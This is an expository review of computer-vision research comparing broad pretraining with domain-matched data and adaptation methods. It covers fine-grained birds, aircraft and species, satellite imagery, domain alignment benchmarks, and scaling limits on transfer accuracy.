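DINOv2 learns from 142 million images without labels. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, fitted a linear probe to its features on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The probe reached 91.64% accuracy, compared with 88.83% for a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels and 93.10% for a model designed for fine-grained recognition.

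For these birds, supporters of broad pretraining are largely right that the features already contain the distinctions between species. DINOv2 was trained without species names, yet one layer of weights on top of its features was enough to separate 200 species. However, its developers carefully selected its training images from a larger pool, so this is not quite a test of pretraining on indiscriminately broad data.

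The result also depends on the training objective. Yu and colleagues found that models trained to tell images apart, or to match images with their own captions, had better features for fine distinctions than models trained mainly to reconstruct images or generate text. A small version of DINOv2 beat a larger reconstruction model, BEiT3, by 8 points on the birds, although the two also differ in training data.

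### Features without names

Features that separate wrens from robins are not enough to determine which bird is called a wren. DINOv2 can't name either bird without some labelled examples. A *vision-language model* can, at least in principle. It has a vision encoder that turns the image into features, a small connector that translates those features into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Much of the detailed evidence comes from open models with about 7 billion parameters, because a linear probe needs access to the features. Larger closed models may do better.

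Yu and colleagues tested one such model, InternVL3, on multiple-choice questions at different levels of detail. It was right 99.76% of the time when it had to tell a bird from an insect, and 90.75% when it had to choose between genera, such as an albatross and a gull. When the options were species within one genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross, its accuracy fell to 61.18%.

A low score like this could mean that the encoder has lost the difference between the species, or that the language model can't connect the difference to a name. Comparing the score with a linear probe on the same model's visual features helps to separate these explanations:

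| Benchmark | Model | Multiple choice, no fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in satellite and aerial images | LLaVA | 60.32% | 94.79% |
| Aircraft in satellite and aerial images | Qwen3.0-VL | 71.34% | 96.03% |
| Aircraft in ordinary photographs | LLaVA | 58.75% | 62.46% |
| Aircraft in ordinary photographs | Qwen3.0-VL | 92.29% | 55.65% |

The probe usually has the harder task, because it must choose among every class in the benchmark, while a multiple-choice question offers a limited set of options. The probe still did far better on the images from above, which strengthens the conclusion that the features were there but the model could not attach the right names to them. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to a shortage of such concepts in the pretraining data, and report that fine-tuning on specialised data substantially improved the answers.

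For ordinary photographs of aircraft, they conclude that the features are too weak. Qwen3.0-VL's scores are poor evidence for that, since a model that puts only 56% of aircraft in the right class out of 100 could still pick the right option from a short list most of the time. How often it would do so depends heavily on the wrong options. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) used the four most confusing wrong answers for each image. On a set of 102 kinds of flower, this made a five-way choice almost as hard as the full task. The image model CLIP scored 78.3% on the five-way choice and 75.2% on the full task.

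Ghosh and colleagues also found that vision-language models can lose names that their own encoders had learned. CLIP learns by matching images to captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by each class name. It averaged 86.7% over four benchmarks, while Molmo, a vision-language model built on CLIP's encoder, averaged 68.4%. Qwen2-VL, the best of the 15 models tested, scored 4.6 points below its encoder.

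Part of this loss may come from coarse text, which can have the same effect as coarse labels. If the caption for a photograph of a wren says only "a small bird on a branch", the features can match it without containing anything specific to wrens. Yu and colleagues ran a linear probe on LLaVA's features before and after the connector, and accuracy on the 200 bird species fell from 79.77% to 73.17%. Coarse text explains only part of the loss, because retraining the connector with text that named the fine categories recovered 2.55 of the 3.10 points lost on dog breeds but only 1.89 of the 6.60 lost on birds.

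Better general training can also help, without any data from the target domain. In experiments based on LLaVA, Ghosh and colleagues gained 5.5 points on fine-grained benchmarks by training the language model along with the connector on image captions, instead of the connector alone. A stronger vision encoder added 4.5 points, and a stronger language model added 7.5. These gains support the claim that a better general model needs less adaptation, but they don't show that it needs none.

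A false hint can also easily override the connection between image and name. When Yu and colleagues added such a hint to true-or-false questions about species, such as a statement that the bird "seems to be a black-footed albatross", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71.49% to 28.69%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### What fine-tuning adds

For LLaVA, Yu and colleagues report scores both for a linear probe on the vision encoder and for the whole model after fine-tuning to name the category. They also give the best scores from models designed for fine-grained recognition:

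| Benchmark | Linear probe | LLaVA after fine-tuning | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 79.77% | 85.60% | 93.10% |
| 120 dog breeds | 81.24% | 86.49% | 97.30% |
| 196 kinds of car | 87.57% | 90.55% | 97.10% |

Without fine-tuning, LLaVA scored 68.81% on multiple-choice questions about the dog breeds. After fine-tuning, it scored 86.49% without being given options, so the gain is larger than the 18-point difference suggests. The fine-tuned model also did better than the probe on all three benchmarks, though here too fine-tuning may have taught it new features instead of making use of existing ones.

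Fine-tuning also made LLaVA's accuracy more even across bird species. Beforehand, its accuracy on true-or-false questions ranged from nearly 90% for some species to about 30% for others. After Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on equal numbers of each species, it did consistently well on all of them, so the species it had done poorly on were not inherently harder to learn. The bird species had been almost absent from LLaVA's image training data, and they think the original unevenness came from what its language model had learned from text.

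FGVC Aircraft is the clearest case where broad features seem to fall short. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a linear probe on general features reached 78.88% and a fine-tuned vision-language model 66.19%, while the specialist model reached 95.40%. Inception v4, trained from scratch on 6,667 photographs of aircraft, had scored 88.8% on the same benchmark in 2018. The experiments differ in architecture and training, and possibly in image size, so Inception v4's ten-point lead over the probe may not be entirely due to features the probe lacked. Still, a much older network did better without any pretraining, so it is hard to argue that broad pretraining had made training on aircraft unnecessary.

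Fine-tuning can weaken a model's general abilities. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained InternVL on fine-grained images, its score on questions about documents fell from 42.43 to 20.36. Mixing the fine-grained data into the general training in equal parts avoided most of this loss, with a document score of 41.11 and slightly better accuracy on birds (83.84% against 83.32%). Because half of the sampled examples came from the target domains, this was still adaptation, done at an earlier stage of training.

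### Rare and lookalike species

*FishNet++* (2025) went beyond birds and asked models to name fish without a list of options. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, named a fish from the right genus for 34.2% of the photographs of frequent species and 14.1% of those of rare ones. Its species-level accuracy can't have exceeded these figures, because getting the species right means getting the genus right. It identified the right family more often, for 53.6% of the photographs of frequent species and 37.4% of those of rare ones. The drop for rare species resembles the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies, though rare fish may also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

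Specialist training does not remove the problem either. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested BioCLIP-2, a model built to identify species, and found that its first choice was right 54.5% of the time. The model has to choose among hundreds of thousands of candidates or more, many of them nearly identical. Some species appear only a handful of times in the training data, too few for the model to learn to distinguish them reliably from similar species. Others are cryptic species, which can look the same in a single photograph, so neither broad pretraining nor adaptation could enable a model to identify them from the image alone.

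## Experiments on broad against closely matched image data

The experiments with merged labels kept the photographs fixed. Other researchers have varied the photographs to see whether pretraining on images largely unrelated to the target helps or hurts a model. If broad pretraining makes adaptation unnecessary, pretraining on a large mixed collection should work at least as well as pretraining on only the images in it that resemble the target.

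### Birds, dogs and a combined collection

Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*, compared two collections as sources for pretraining, ImageNet and the 2017 version of iNaturalist. iNaturalist has only about half as many photographs (665,000) but about five times as many classes (5,089). Cui and colleagues trained Inception-v3, a standard image network, from scratch on each collection and on the two combined. They also trained it on 585 classes that they had picked from the combined collection for their similarity to the targets, mostly birds. They then fine-tuned all the weights on each of seven smaller datasets:

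| Target | Training images per class | ImageNet | iNaturalist | Both | 585 chosen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species (CUB-200) | 30 | 82.84% | 89.26% | 85.84% | 88.76% |
| 555 kinds of bird (NABirds) | 43 | 82.01% | 87.91% | 83.98% | 87.89% |
| 120 dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) | 100 | 84.19% | 78.46% | 82.36% | 85.23% |
| 196 kinds of car (Stanford Cars) | 42 | 91.31% | 88.31% | 91.38% | 90.58% |
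| 100 types of aircraft (FGVC Aircraft) | 67 | 85.49% | 82.61% | 85.21% | 86.13% |
| 102 kinds of flower (Flowers-102) | 20 | 96.26% | 97.64% | 97.07% | 97.37% |
| 101 dishes (Food-101) | 750 | 88.65% | 88.80% | 88.45% | 88.37% |

The combined collection contains every iNaturalist training photograph, but pretraining on it scored 3.4 points lower on CUB-200 than pretraining on iNaturalist alone. On dogs, it scored 1.8 points lower than ImageNet alone. Fine-tuning every weight on the target did not close either gap. The chosen subset had fewer than a tenth of the combined collection's classes, but beat it by about 3 points on both CUB-200 and dogs. The subset did not beat iNaturalist on birds, and it was slightly worse than the combined collection on cars and food. Its main advantage was that a single network did well on both birds and dogs.

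The extra photographs hurt accuracy only after transfer to a new set of birds, and it is not clear why. Limited network capacity seems an unlikely cause, because the combined network did slightly better than the separate networks at their own tasks. Its error was 30.3% on iNaturalist's species, against 31.2% for the network trained on iNaturalist alone, and 21.5% on ImageNet, against 21.7% for the network trained on ImageNet alone.

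### Measuring how close a source is

Cui and colleagues chose the 585 classes with a measure called *earth mover's distance*. It treats each source class as a pile of earth and each target class as a hole, with sizes equal to their shares of the images. The distance is the least work needed to move all the earth into the holes:

d(S, T) = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ ‖g(sᵢ) − g(tⱼ)‖

Here g(sᵢ) and g(tⱼ) are the average features of source class i and target class j, and fᵢⱼ is the amount of earth moved from sᵢ to tⱼ. Cui and colleagues picked a subset by measuring the distance from each source class to the whole target and keeping the nearest classes. Accuracy after fine-tuning was higher when the source was closer by this measure, except on Food-101.

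The features g came from a network trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled photographs. So even here, a broadly pretrained model was useful for finding the narrower data.

The measure penalises broad sources. Suppose the target contains only birds, and that source classes of birds are 2 units away from it and source classes of trucks are 10 units away. A source containing only birds has a distance of 2, while one that is half birds and half trucks has a distance of 6, even if it contains just as many birds.

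A more recent method, *TLDChoiceNet* (2026), also compares datasets without training on them. Its two simple measures of similarity explained up to 97% of the variation in accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Specialists drawn from 300 million photographs

Cui and colleagues' combined collection is small by later standards. Ngiam, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning with Specialist Models*, ran a similar test on JFT, which has 18,291 classes. They first removed about 48,000 near-duplicates of the target photographs, so no network could gain from pretraining on the test images.

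On Birdsnap, a dataset of 500 bird species, Inception-v3 reached 80.7% accuracy after pretraining on JFT's 5.4 million bird photographs. After pretraining on all 300 million photographs, it reached 74.2%, a point lower than with no pretraining. Pretraining on a poorly matched subset could do more harm. On FGVC Aircraft, pretraining on JFT's cars gave 82.1%, compared with 88.3% for training from scratch.

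Ngiam and colleagues also automated the choice of data. They ran a network trained on all of JFT on the target photographs and averaged its predictions, which gave an estimate P_T(y) of how common each JFT label y would be in the target. They then divided this by the label's frequency in JFT:

w(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y)

This is importance weighting applied to pretraining. It needs target photographs but not their labels. Ngiam and colleagues drew 80 million examples from JFT according to these weights, with repeats, and pretrained a new network on them. They did this for Inception-v3 and for AmoebaNet-B, a much larger network with over 550 million weights:

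| Target | Inception-v3, all of JFT | Inception-v3, weighted | AmoebaNet-B, all of JFT | AmoebaNet-B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 74.2% | 81.7% | 80.3% | 85.1% |
| 37 cat and dog breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pets) | 92.5% | 97.1% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 94.0% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 88.2% | 94.1% | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| Food-101 | 88.6% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
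| 10 everyday classes (CIFAR-10) | 97.6% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The gain from weighting was smaller for the larger network on every target, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10, the least specialised of them. Ngiam and colleagues suggest that networks trained on everything lack the capacity to do well on all fine-grained classes, so they do better on some at the expense of others. This explanation fits their own results better than those of Cui and colleagues.

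The length of training may explain part of the gap. Inception-v3 processed about 2 billion images in every pretraining run, which is nearly 400 passes through the bird subset but only about seven through all of JFT. The general network was therefore trained on each bird image far less often. A longer general run might have done better, but it would have required much more computation.

Another of their experiments varied only the label proportions, keeping the amount of data and the set of labels fixed. Pretraining on 80 million images from the 4,000 JFT labels most relevant to pets gave 97.1% with the calculated weights, 95.3% with equal weights, and 84.9% with the weights reversed. Adding more distinct images also hurt performance once it moved the label proportions away from the target's.

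Weighting the pretraining data cannot add detail that the data lacks. ImageNet has only coarse classes of aircraft, and weighting it lowered Inception-v3's score on FGVC Aircraft from 88.8% to 87.8%.

The method also takes a lot of compute, because each new target needs its own pretraining run. *Scalable Transfer Learning with Expert Models* (2020) avoids this by training a set of specialized models in advance and choosing one for each target. Choosing among 240 models was 500 to 1,000 times faster than training a new one on reweighted data.

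### Rebalancing data the network has already seen

Cui and colleagues also found that adaptation helped when the target contained nothing new. About 1,500 of iNaturalist's species have fewer than 30 training photographs, and the most common species has about 435 times as many as the rarest. Rare species therefore contribute little to a network's average loss, so training to minimise that loss does little to improve accuracy on them.

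In one experiment, researchers trained a network on all of iNaturalist, then trained it further, at a very low learning rate, on a subset with a more even number of photographs per species. After this second stage, the error fell from 29.89% to 24.15% for species with fewer than 100 photographs, and from 19.28% to 17.33% for the rest.

This was pure refinement, since the network had already trained on every photograph in the subset with the same labels. Some of the gain probably came from extra training at a low learning rate, which would explain why common species improved too. But rare species improved almost three times as much, which suggests the new proportions also mattered.

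Raising the image size from 299 to 560 pixels helped even more, cutting Inception-v3's overall error on iNaturalist from 29.9% to 25.4%. The second round of training then cut it to 22.7%.

### Mixed data without labels

All these networks learned from labels, so adding photographs also added classes to separate. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (Cole, Yang and colleagues, 2021) avoided this complication by using SimCLR, a self-supervised method that makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to pick out the matching pair from among copies of other photographs.

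One study pretrained the same network separately on a million images from each of four collections: ImageNet, a later version of iNaturalist, Places365 (photographs of scenes) and GLC20 (images taken from above). For every target, a linear probe did best when the pretraining images came from the same collection as the target. On iNaturalist, the probe reached 49.3% with iNaturalist pretraining, 37.3% with ImageNet and 18.7% with GLC20. Even for GLC20, whose images are rather uniform, pretraining on its own images gave better features than pretraining on the more varied ImageNet.

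They also mixed the collections in equal parts:

| Pretraining images | iNaturalist | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 from the target's own collection | 45.1% | 60.8% | 48.5% |
| The same 250,000 plus 750,000 from the other three | 41.0% | 57.4% | 48.2% |
| 1 million from the target's own collection | 49.3% | 64.4% | 50.1% |

Quadrupling the data with images from other sources made the features worse, slightly in some cases and clearly in others. The one exception was a smaller mixture, in which adding ImageNet to Places365 raised accuracy on Places365 from 48.5% to 49.0%.

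Cole and colleagues suggest that varied images make the matching task too easy. A network can tell a beetle from a satellite image without learning anything about beetles, but it needs finer features to tell one beetle from another. If this is right, the harm depends on the pretraining objective and might be avoidable. They did not test this explanation directly, and they warn that the pattern may differ for much larger datasets and models. The mixture results also come from linear probes, which tend to exaggerate differences that fine-tuning can reduce.

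### Where breadth does little harm

*Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2021) reached a conclusion more favourable to broad pretraining. It reports over 2,000 experiments on 20 datasets, including everyday photographs, street scenes, rooms, and aerial and underwater images. The tasks were more complex than naming an object. They included semantic segmentation, in which the network must label every pixel as road, car, person and so on.

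Every network in the main experiments was first pretrained on ImageNet. Some were then trained on a second source before being fine-tuned on the target, to test whether this extra step helped. A second source that shared the target's task and domain improved the score by more than 2% in 69% of cases with small target sets. A source that shared only the task improved the score by that much in 14% of cases and lowered it by more than 2% in 55%.

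The direction of transfer also mattered. Everyday photographs include streets and rooms, so they were a good source for both, but street scenes and rooms were never a good source for everyday photographs. Mensink and colleagues concluded that the source should include the target's domain but can be much broader.

They tested this by comparing several measures of distance with the gains from transfer, after limiting every source to at most 1,500 images. The correlations below are Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated:

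| Measure of distance | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|
| From each target image to its nearest source image | 0.42 |
| Earth mover's distance between the two sets | 0.20 |
| From each source image to its nearest target image | 0.06 |

The last row is good evidence for broad pretraining. Having many images unlike the target hardly hurt a source, as long as it also had images close to the target. Earth mover's distance did less well, probably because it counts those irrelevant images against the source.

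Mensink and colleagues also trained a segmentation network on a mixture of seven datasets from several domains. It improved on ImageNet pretraining for all ten targets they tried. That reliability is very useful to somebody who has many targets or does not know the target in advance, since pretraining on the wrong single domain often hurts performance. But in seven of the ten cases, pretraining on the largest single dataset from the target's own domain scored more than 2% higher than pretraining on the mixture. The mixture included those large datasets, so this is the same pattern that Cui and colleagues found with birds.

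The harm may have been smaller here because the task was different. Separating road from pavement depends less on subtle features than separating two species of sparrow, and in the other experiments broad data did the most harm on fine-grained classes.

### How much target data there is

Closely matched pretraining data should matter less when the target has plenty of its own data. Mensink and colleagues found this when they compared small target sets, usually of 150 images, with full ones. The best second source raised the score by more than 10% for 67% of targets with small sets, but for only 19% with full sets.

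Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, studied this effect in more detail by training more than 4,000 networks. They pretrained networks on captioned images from sources including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, then fine-tuned them on nine target datasets. With a few images per class, the choice of source made a noticeable difference. With all the target data, accuracy averaged 82.4% with the best source for each target, 79.5% with the worst, and 65.7% with training from scratch.

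The difference persisted on some datasets. It was 7.5 points on a dataset of textures and 4.7 on Oxford-IIIT Pets, both of which have relatively few images per class. The Reddit collection was the best source for pets, and "cat" and "dog" are among the most common words in its captions.

This result limits the case for matching, but it does not contradict the experiments with birds. Entezari and colleagues compared sources that were all fairly broad. The small differences between them show that one general collection is often about as good as another, but leave open whether a collection chosen for the target would add anything.

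A well-matched pretraining source can still help when target data is plentiful. On Food-101, which has 750 training images per class, Ngiam and colleagues reached 93.5% accuracy by pretraining on JFT's 18 million food photographs, compared with 88.6% using all of JFT. Cui and colleagues used the same type of network, but their Food-101 scores barely changed between pretraining sources. They think the number of training images per class left pretraining little to add. A likelier explanation is that neither ImageNet nor iNaturalist had enough detailed food classes for the choice between them to matter.

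A much larger amount of general data can sometimes make up for a poorer match to the target task. Entezari and colleagues compared pretraining on ImageNet's labels with pretraining on LAION, a very large collection of web images and captions. On CIFAR-100, LAION overtook ImageNet with 15 times as many images. On three other targets, it needed about 2,000 times as many. On pets, ImageNet remained well ahead of 2 billion LAION images, probably because ImageNet includes many of the same breeds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the match, because ImageNet also has much more reliable labels, which helped a great deal in the team's own tests.

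When target data are very scarce, the choice of pretrained model can matter more than the method of adaptation. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this on ten datasets, where many sophisticated methods had almost no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning may need more data than is available. Kornblith and colleagues found that a linear probe did as well as fine-tuning or better with between 47 and 800 target images in total.

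### Web-scale and domain-trained models since 2025

Current general models learn from far more images than most of these experiments used. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a self-supervised successor to DINOv2 whose largest version has about 7 billion weights. With those weights frozen, it scored 63.0 on ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark, matching ONE-PEACE, whose 2.2 billion weights were all trained for the task. This supports the view that broad features can be good enough without fine-tuning. But the system still needed a decoder with 927 million weights to turn the features into labels, and that decoder was trained on two other datasets and then on ADE20K itself.

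DINOv3 also comes in a version trained on satellite images instead of web images. On the classification tasks of GEO-Bench, a benchmark for images of the Earth, the 7-billion-weight web version averaged 81.6 and the satellite version of the same size averaged 81.1. The web version had no disadvantage on these tasks, even though satellite images look very different from ordinary photographs.

Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, compared five such pairs. In each pair, the general and satellite models share a training objective and an architecture. They fitted linear probes on 10% of the images in five datasets of scenes from above, such as tennis courts and storage tanks:

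| Satellite model | Pretraining data of its general counterpart | Change in accuracy with the satellite model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SatDINO | ImageNet | +0.1 to +1.9 |
| Scale-MAE | ImageNet | −2.2 to +4.7 |
| RemoteCLIP | 400 million web images with captions | +0.4 to +1.7 |
| SatMAE | ImageNet | −8.8 to −1.2 |
| DINOv3, satellite version | 1.7 billion web images | −22.5 to −1.6 |

The RemoteCLIP row leaves out two datasets whose images were in that model's pretraining data. The DINOv3 row is for smaller versions with about 300 million weights. The satellite version trailed by the most on a dataset with only 210 training images. The paired models generally differed most when labels were scarcest.

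SatMAE and Scale-MAE were trained on the same satellite images with the same basic objective, yet one was worse than its general counterpart and the other was mostly better. Training on images from the right domain therefore does not guarantee good features, because details of the training method can matter more.

The pairs also differ in how broad the general model's training data is. Three of the satellite models were compared with a model trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. The satellite version of DINOv3, trained on 493 million images, was compared with a version trained on 1.7 billion web images, more than three times as many, and scored lower on every dataset. RemoteCLIP was the only satellite model to improve on a web-scale counterpart, and it was built by training that counterpart further on captioned overhead images. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, but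 they suggest that domain data may work better as an addition to broad pretraining than as a replacement for it.

*BioCLIP* (2023) took the same approach to species recognition. It started from the general model CLIP and continued its training on 10 million images of organisms, with their scientific names as captions. Its successor, *BioCLIP 2* (2025), used about 200 million images and achieved the best accuracy on species classification at the time. Its features also preserved differences within a species, although its labels did not describe them. A specialist model can therefore train on very large datasets too, at least in a field where people have photographed and named hundreds of thousands of species.

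## Studies of many models: does scale close the gap?

In its narrowest form, the claim is that large pretrained vision models no longer benefit from alignment methods, which learn from labelled source images and unlabelled target images. The best evidence for this comes from studies that compare many networks on the same targets. These studies also show whether other kinds of adaptation help less as models get larger and train on more data.

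### Newer networks against older alignment methods

Office-Home, a common benchmark for alignment methods, has about 15,000 pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: photographs, product images, clip art and art. A method trains on labelled pictures in one style and unlabelled pictures in another, and its score is its accuracy on the second style. DomainNet works the same way, with 586,000 pictures, 345 classes and six styles, including the rough drawings of Quickdraw. Most published methods started from a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet.

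Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, kept the benchmarks but replaced the ResNet with newer networks. One was ConvNeXt-XL, pretrained on the 14.1 million images and 22,000 classes of ImageNet-22K. Another was the image encoder of ALBEF, a model pretrained partly on web images with captions. They fine-tuned each network on labelled photographs only and tested it on the other styles:

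| Network and training | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, best alignment method with one source style | 72.8% | 27.9% |
| ResNet, best alignment method with several source styles | 72.3% | 44.8% |
| ConvNeXt-XL, photographs only | 83.5% | 45.3% |
| ALBEF, photographs only | 80.4% | 50.3% |

On Office-Home, the newer networks easily beat the alignment methods without training on any target images. On DomainNet, ConvNeXt-XL led the best alignment method by only half a point, but that method had the advantage of labels from several styles. It also scored higher on Quickdraw, with 18.9% against 12.8% for ALBEF.

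Part of the older methods' apparent benefit came from weak baselines. Kim and colleagues report scores from earlier papers that average 51.7% for a ResNet-50 trained only on Office-Home's photographs. When they trained the same network themselves, it reached 64.1%, slightly above the published score of DANN, a well-known alignment method.

The newer networks differ from the ResNets in architecture, size and pretraining data, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every combination. Where they could change only the data, the effect was large. Pretraining a smaller ConvNeXt on ImageNet-22K instead of the standard ImageNet raised its accuracy on paintings of 200 bird species by 19.8 points.

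### Adding alignment to the newer networks

A new network can beat an old one that uses alignment and still benefit from alignment itself. Kim and colleagues tested this with five methods. The best on average was CDAN, from 2018, which trains a small classifier to tell source features from target features, and trains the main network to produce features that the classifier can't tell apart. These are the results for ConvNeXt-XL:

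| Target | Source images only | With CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 83.5% | 89.5% |
| DomainNet | 45.3% | 51.2% |
| Paintings of 200 bird species | 71.9% | 83.7% |
| Animals photographed by camera traps in new places | 81.5% | 82.5% |

The largest gain was on the bird paintings, where CDAN removed about two-fifths of the remaining errors. The source images were labeled photographs of the same 200 species, so only the style was new.

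Alignment can also lower accuracy. DANN lowered ConvNeXt-XL's accuracy on the camera-trap images from 81.5% to 66.2%, and MDD, a newer method than CDAN, lowered its DomainNet score to 42.8%. Every method probably improved accuracy on Office-Home's clip art, although Kim and colleagues report the opposite. One of their tables gives the unadapted ConvNeXt-XL 74.0% on clip art and 85.1% on art, and another swaps the two figures. The clip art figure is probably 74.0%, because clip art was harder than art for all their other networks, and every method scored above 74.0%.

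### Larger vision models since 2025

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rein++*, repeated this kind of test with models of up to 6 billion weights. The task was to label every pixel of a street scene. The source was GTAV, a set of 24,966 labelled scenes from a video game, and the target was Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs. They kept each pretrained model frozen and trained a small number of added weights and a decoder. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 19 classes, and 100 would be perfect:

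| Pretrained model | GTAV only | GTAV and unlabelled Cityscapes images | GTAV and two more synthetic datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 62.4 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| EVA02, large | 67.8 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| DINOv2, large | 70.7 | 76.9 | 78.5 |
| DINOv2, giant | 71.9 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| Radio, giant | 71.9 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| InternVL-C, 6 billion weights | 71.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

Adapting with unlabelled target images raised every model's score by 5 to 10 points, and the weakest model gained the most. But the adaptation method also used SAM2, a general model that outlines objects without naming them. Without the module that uses SAM2, the large DINOv2 scored 71.8, only 1.1 points more than with no adaptation, so most of its gain depended on a second broadly pretrained model.

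The last column also shows that adding about 17,000 labelled synthetic scenes, without any Cityscapes images, matched or beat adaptation for four of the six models. Synthetic labels are cheap, so improving the source data may often be easier than alignment.

The gain nearly disappeared when the training and test images were both real photographs. Wei and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A model trained without ACDC images scored 77.6, while adapted versions of DINOv2 and Radio scored between 77.7 and 78.4. This comparison is loose because the adapted scores come from several pretrained models and the unadapted score from only one.

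Training more of the model on source data does not always improve results. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) notes that fine-tuning can make a model less robust when conditions change. When Wei and colleagues trained the large DINOv2 on GTAV and tested it on Cityscapes, it scored 65.7 with the whole model fine-tuned and 68.1 with only the decoder trained.

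### Adapting CLIP without labels

CLIP can classify pictures from class names alone, so it needs no source images. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *COSMO* that CLIP scores 79.1% on Office-Home this way, while the best older method in their comparison that adapts without CLIP scores 73.5%. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) also concludes that unadapted CLIP easily beats various older methods.

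Methods that combine CLIP with unlabelled target images do better still. Li and colleagues reached 86.4% with a separate network that learned from both CLIP and a model trained on source images. The 7-point difference from CLIP does not measure how much CLIP would gain, because the final network isn't CLIP. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) reports similar advantages over CLIP on four benchmarks, from 5.6% to 13.0%.

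The labelled source images seem to contribute little to these results. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' method on clip art was 76.4%, 76.1% or 75.5%, depending on which of the other three styles was the source. *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* describes the same pattern in other methods and attributes it to their heavy reliance on CLIP's predictions.

This reliance works less well when CLIP's predictions are poor. *Unified modality separation* (2025) reports that methods that keep CLIP frozen perform worse on Quickdraw than methods that fine-tune the whole model.

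*Test-time adaptation* offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a trained model updating itself during use on the unlabelled images it receives. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applied this to CLIP on images artificially blurred, distorted or otherwise corrupted. The method adjusts the image encoder so that the main directions of variation in its features match those of the class names. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 32.2% on corrupted ImageNet images and from 61.2% to 76.3% on corrupted CIFAR-10.

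The gain depended on the corruption. On ImageNet images with altered brightness, which CLIP already handled fairly well, accuracy rose by less than 3 points, but on images with elastic distortion it rose from 12.7% to 29.4%. An older method, TENT, lowered CLIP's accuracy from 37.9% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10 images with one kind of noise. Maharana and colleagues warn that a model learning from its own wrong guesses can compound its errors.

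### Where target accuracy levels off

If bigger models and more data kept improving performance on every target task, adaptation might eventually add nothing. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, with more than 4,800 experiments on networks of ten million to ten billion weights. Each network was pretrained on labelled images from either JFT or ImageNet-21K. In most tests, a linear probe learned the target task from at most 25 images per class.

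Abnar and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy on a target against its accuracy on the pretraining task. For most targets the curve flattened well below 100%. They modelled it as

e_T = k · e_P^α + c

where e_T is the error on the target and e_P the error on the pretraining task. The constants k, α and c are fitted separately for each target, and c is the error that would remain if the pretraining error fell to zero. Take the invented values k = 0.5, α = 1 and c = 0.1. Cutting the pretraining error from 40% to 20% lowers the target error from 30% to 20%. The next halving lowers it only to 15%, and no further progress in pretraining can bring it below 10%.

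Abnar and colleagues fitted the curve to the upper edge of the cloud of points, formed by joining the best networks with straight lines. Any point on such a line is achievable, because picking one of two networks at random for each image gives an accuracy between theirs. An average through the whole cloud would depend on how many mediocre networks people had trained. As a check, they fitted the curve without the networks that were most accurate in pretraining and used it to predict those networks' target accuracy. The errors were small, and about ten times smaller than with a curve fitted to every point.

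The leftover error c limits what improving one kind of pretraining can achieve with a given amount of target data. It is not simply noise in the target's labels, since it changed with the pretraining dataset and usually fell when the probe had more target images. More target labels can lower it, which is an argument for adaptation.

Performance levelled off first on the targets that differed most from the pretraining task, such as images of colon tissue and aerial images of land use. For the tissue images, features from the fifth or sixth layer worked better than those from the end of the network, so a probe on the last layer understates what the network has learned. However, the same general pattern appeared when Abnar and colleagues fine-tuned every weight on 1,000 target images.

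They also varied network size, the amount of JFT data and training length separately, and all three moved networks along the same curve. Other settings, such as weight decay on the last layer, moved them off it. Stronger decay could lower pretraining accuracy while improving transfer, but the best amount differed between targets, so no single version of a network was best for all of them.

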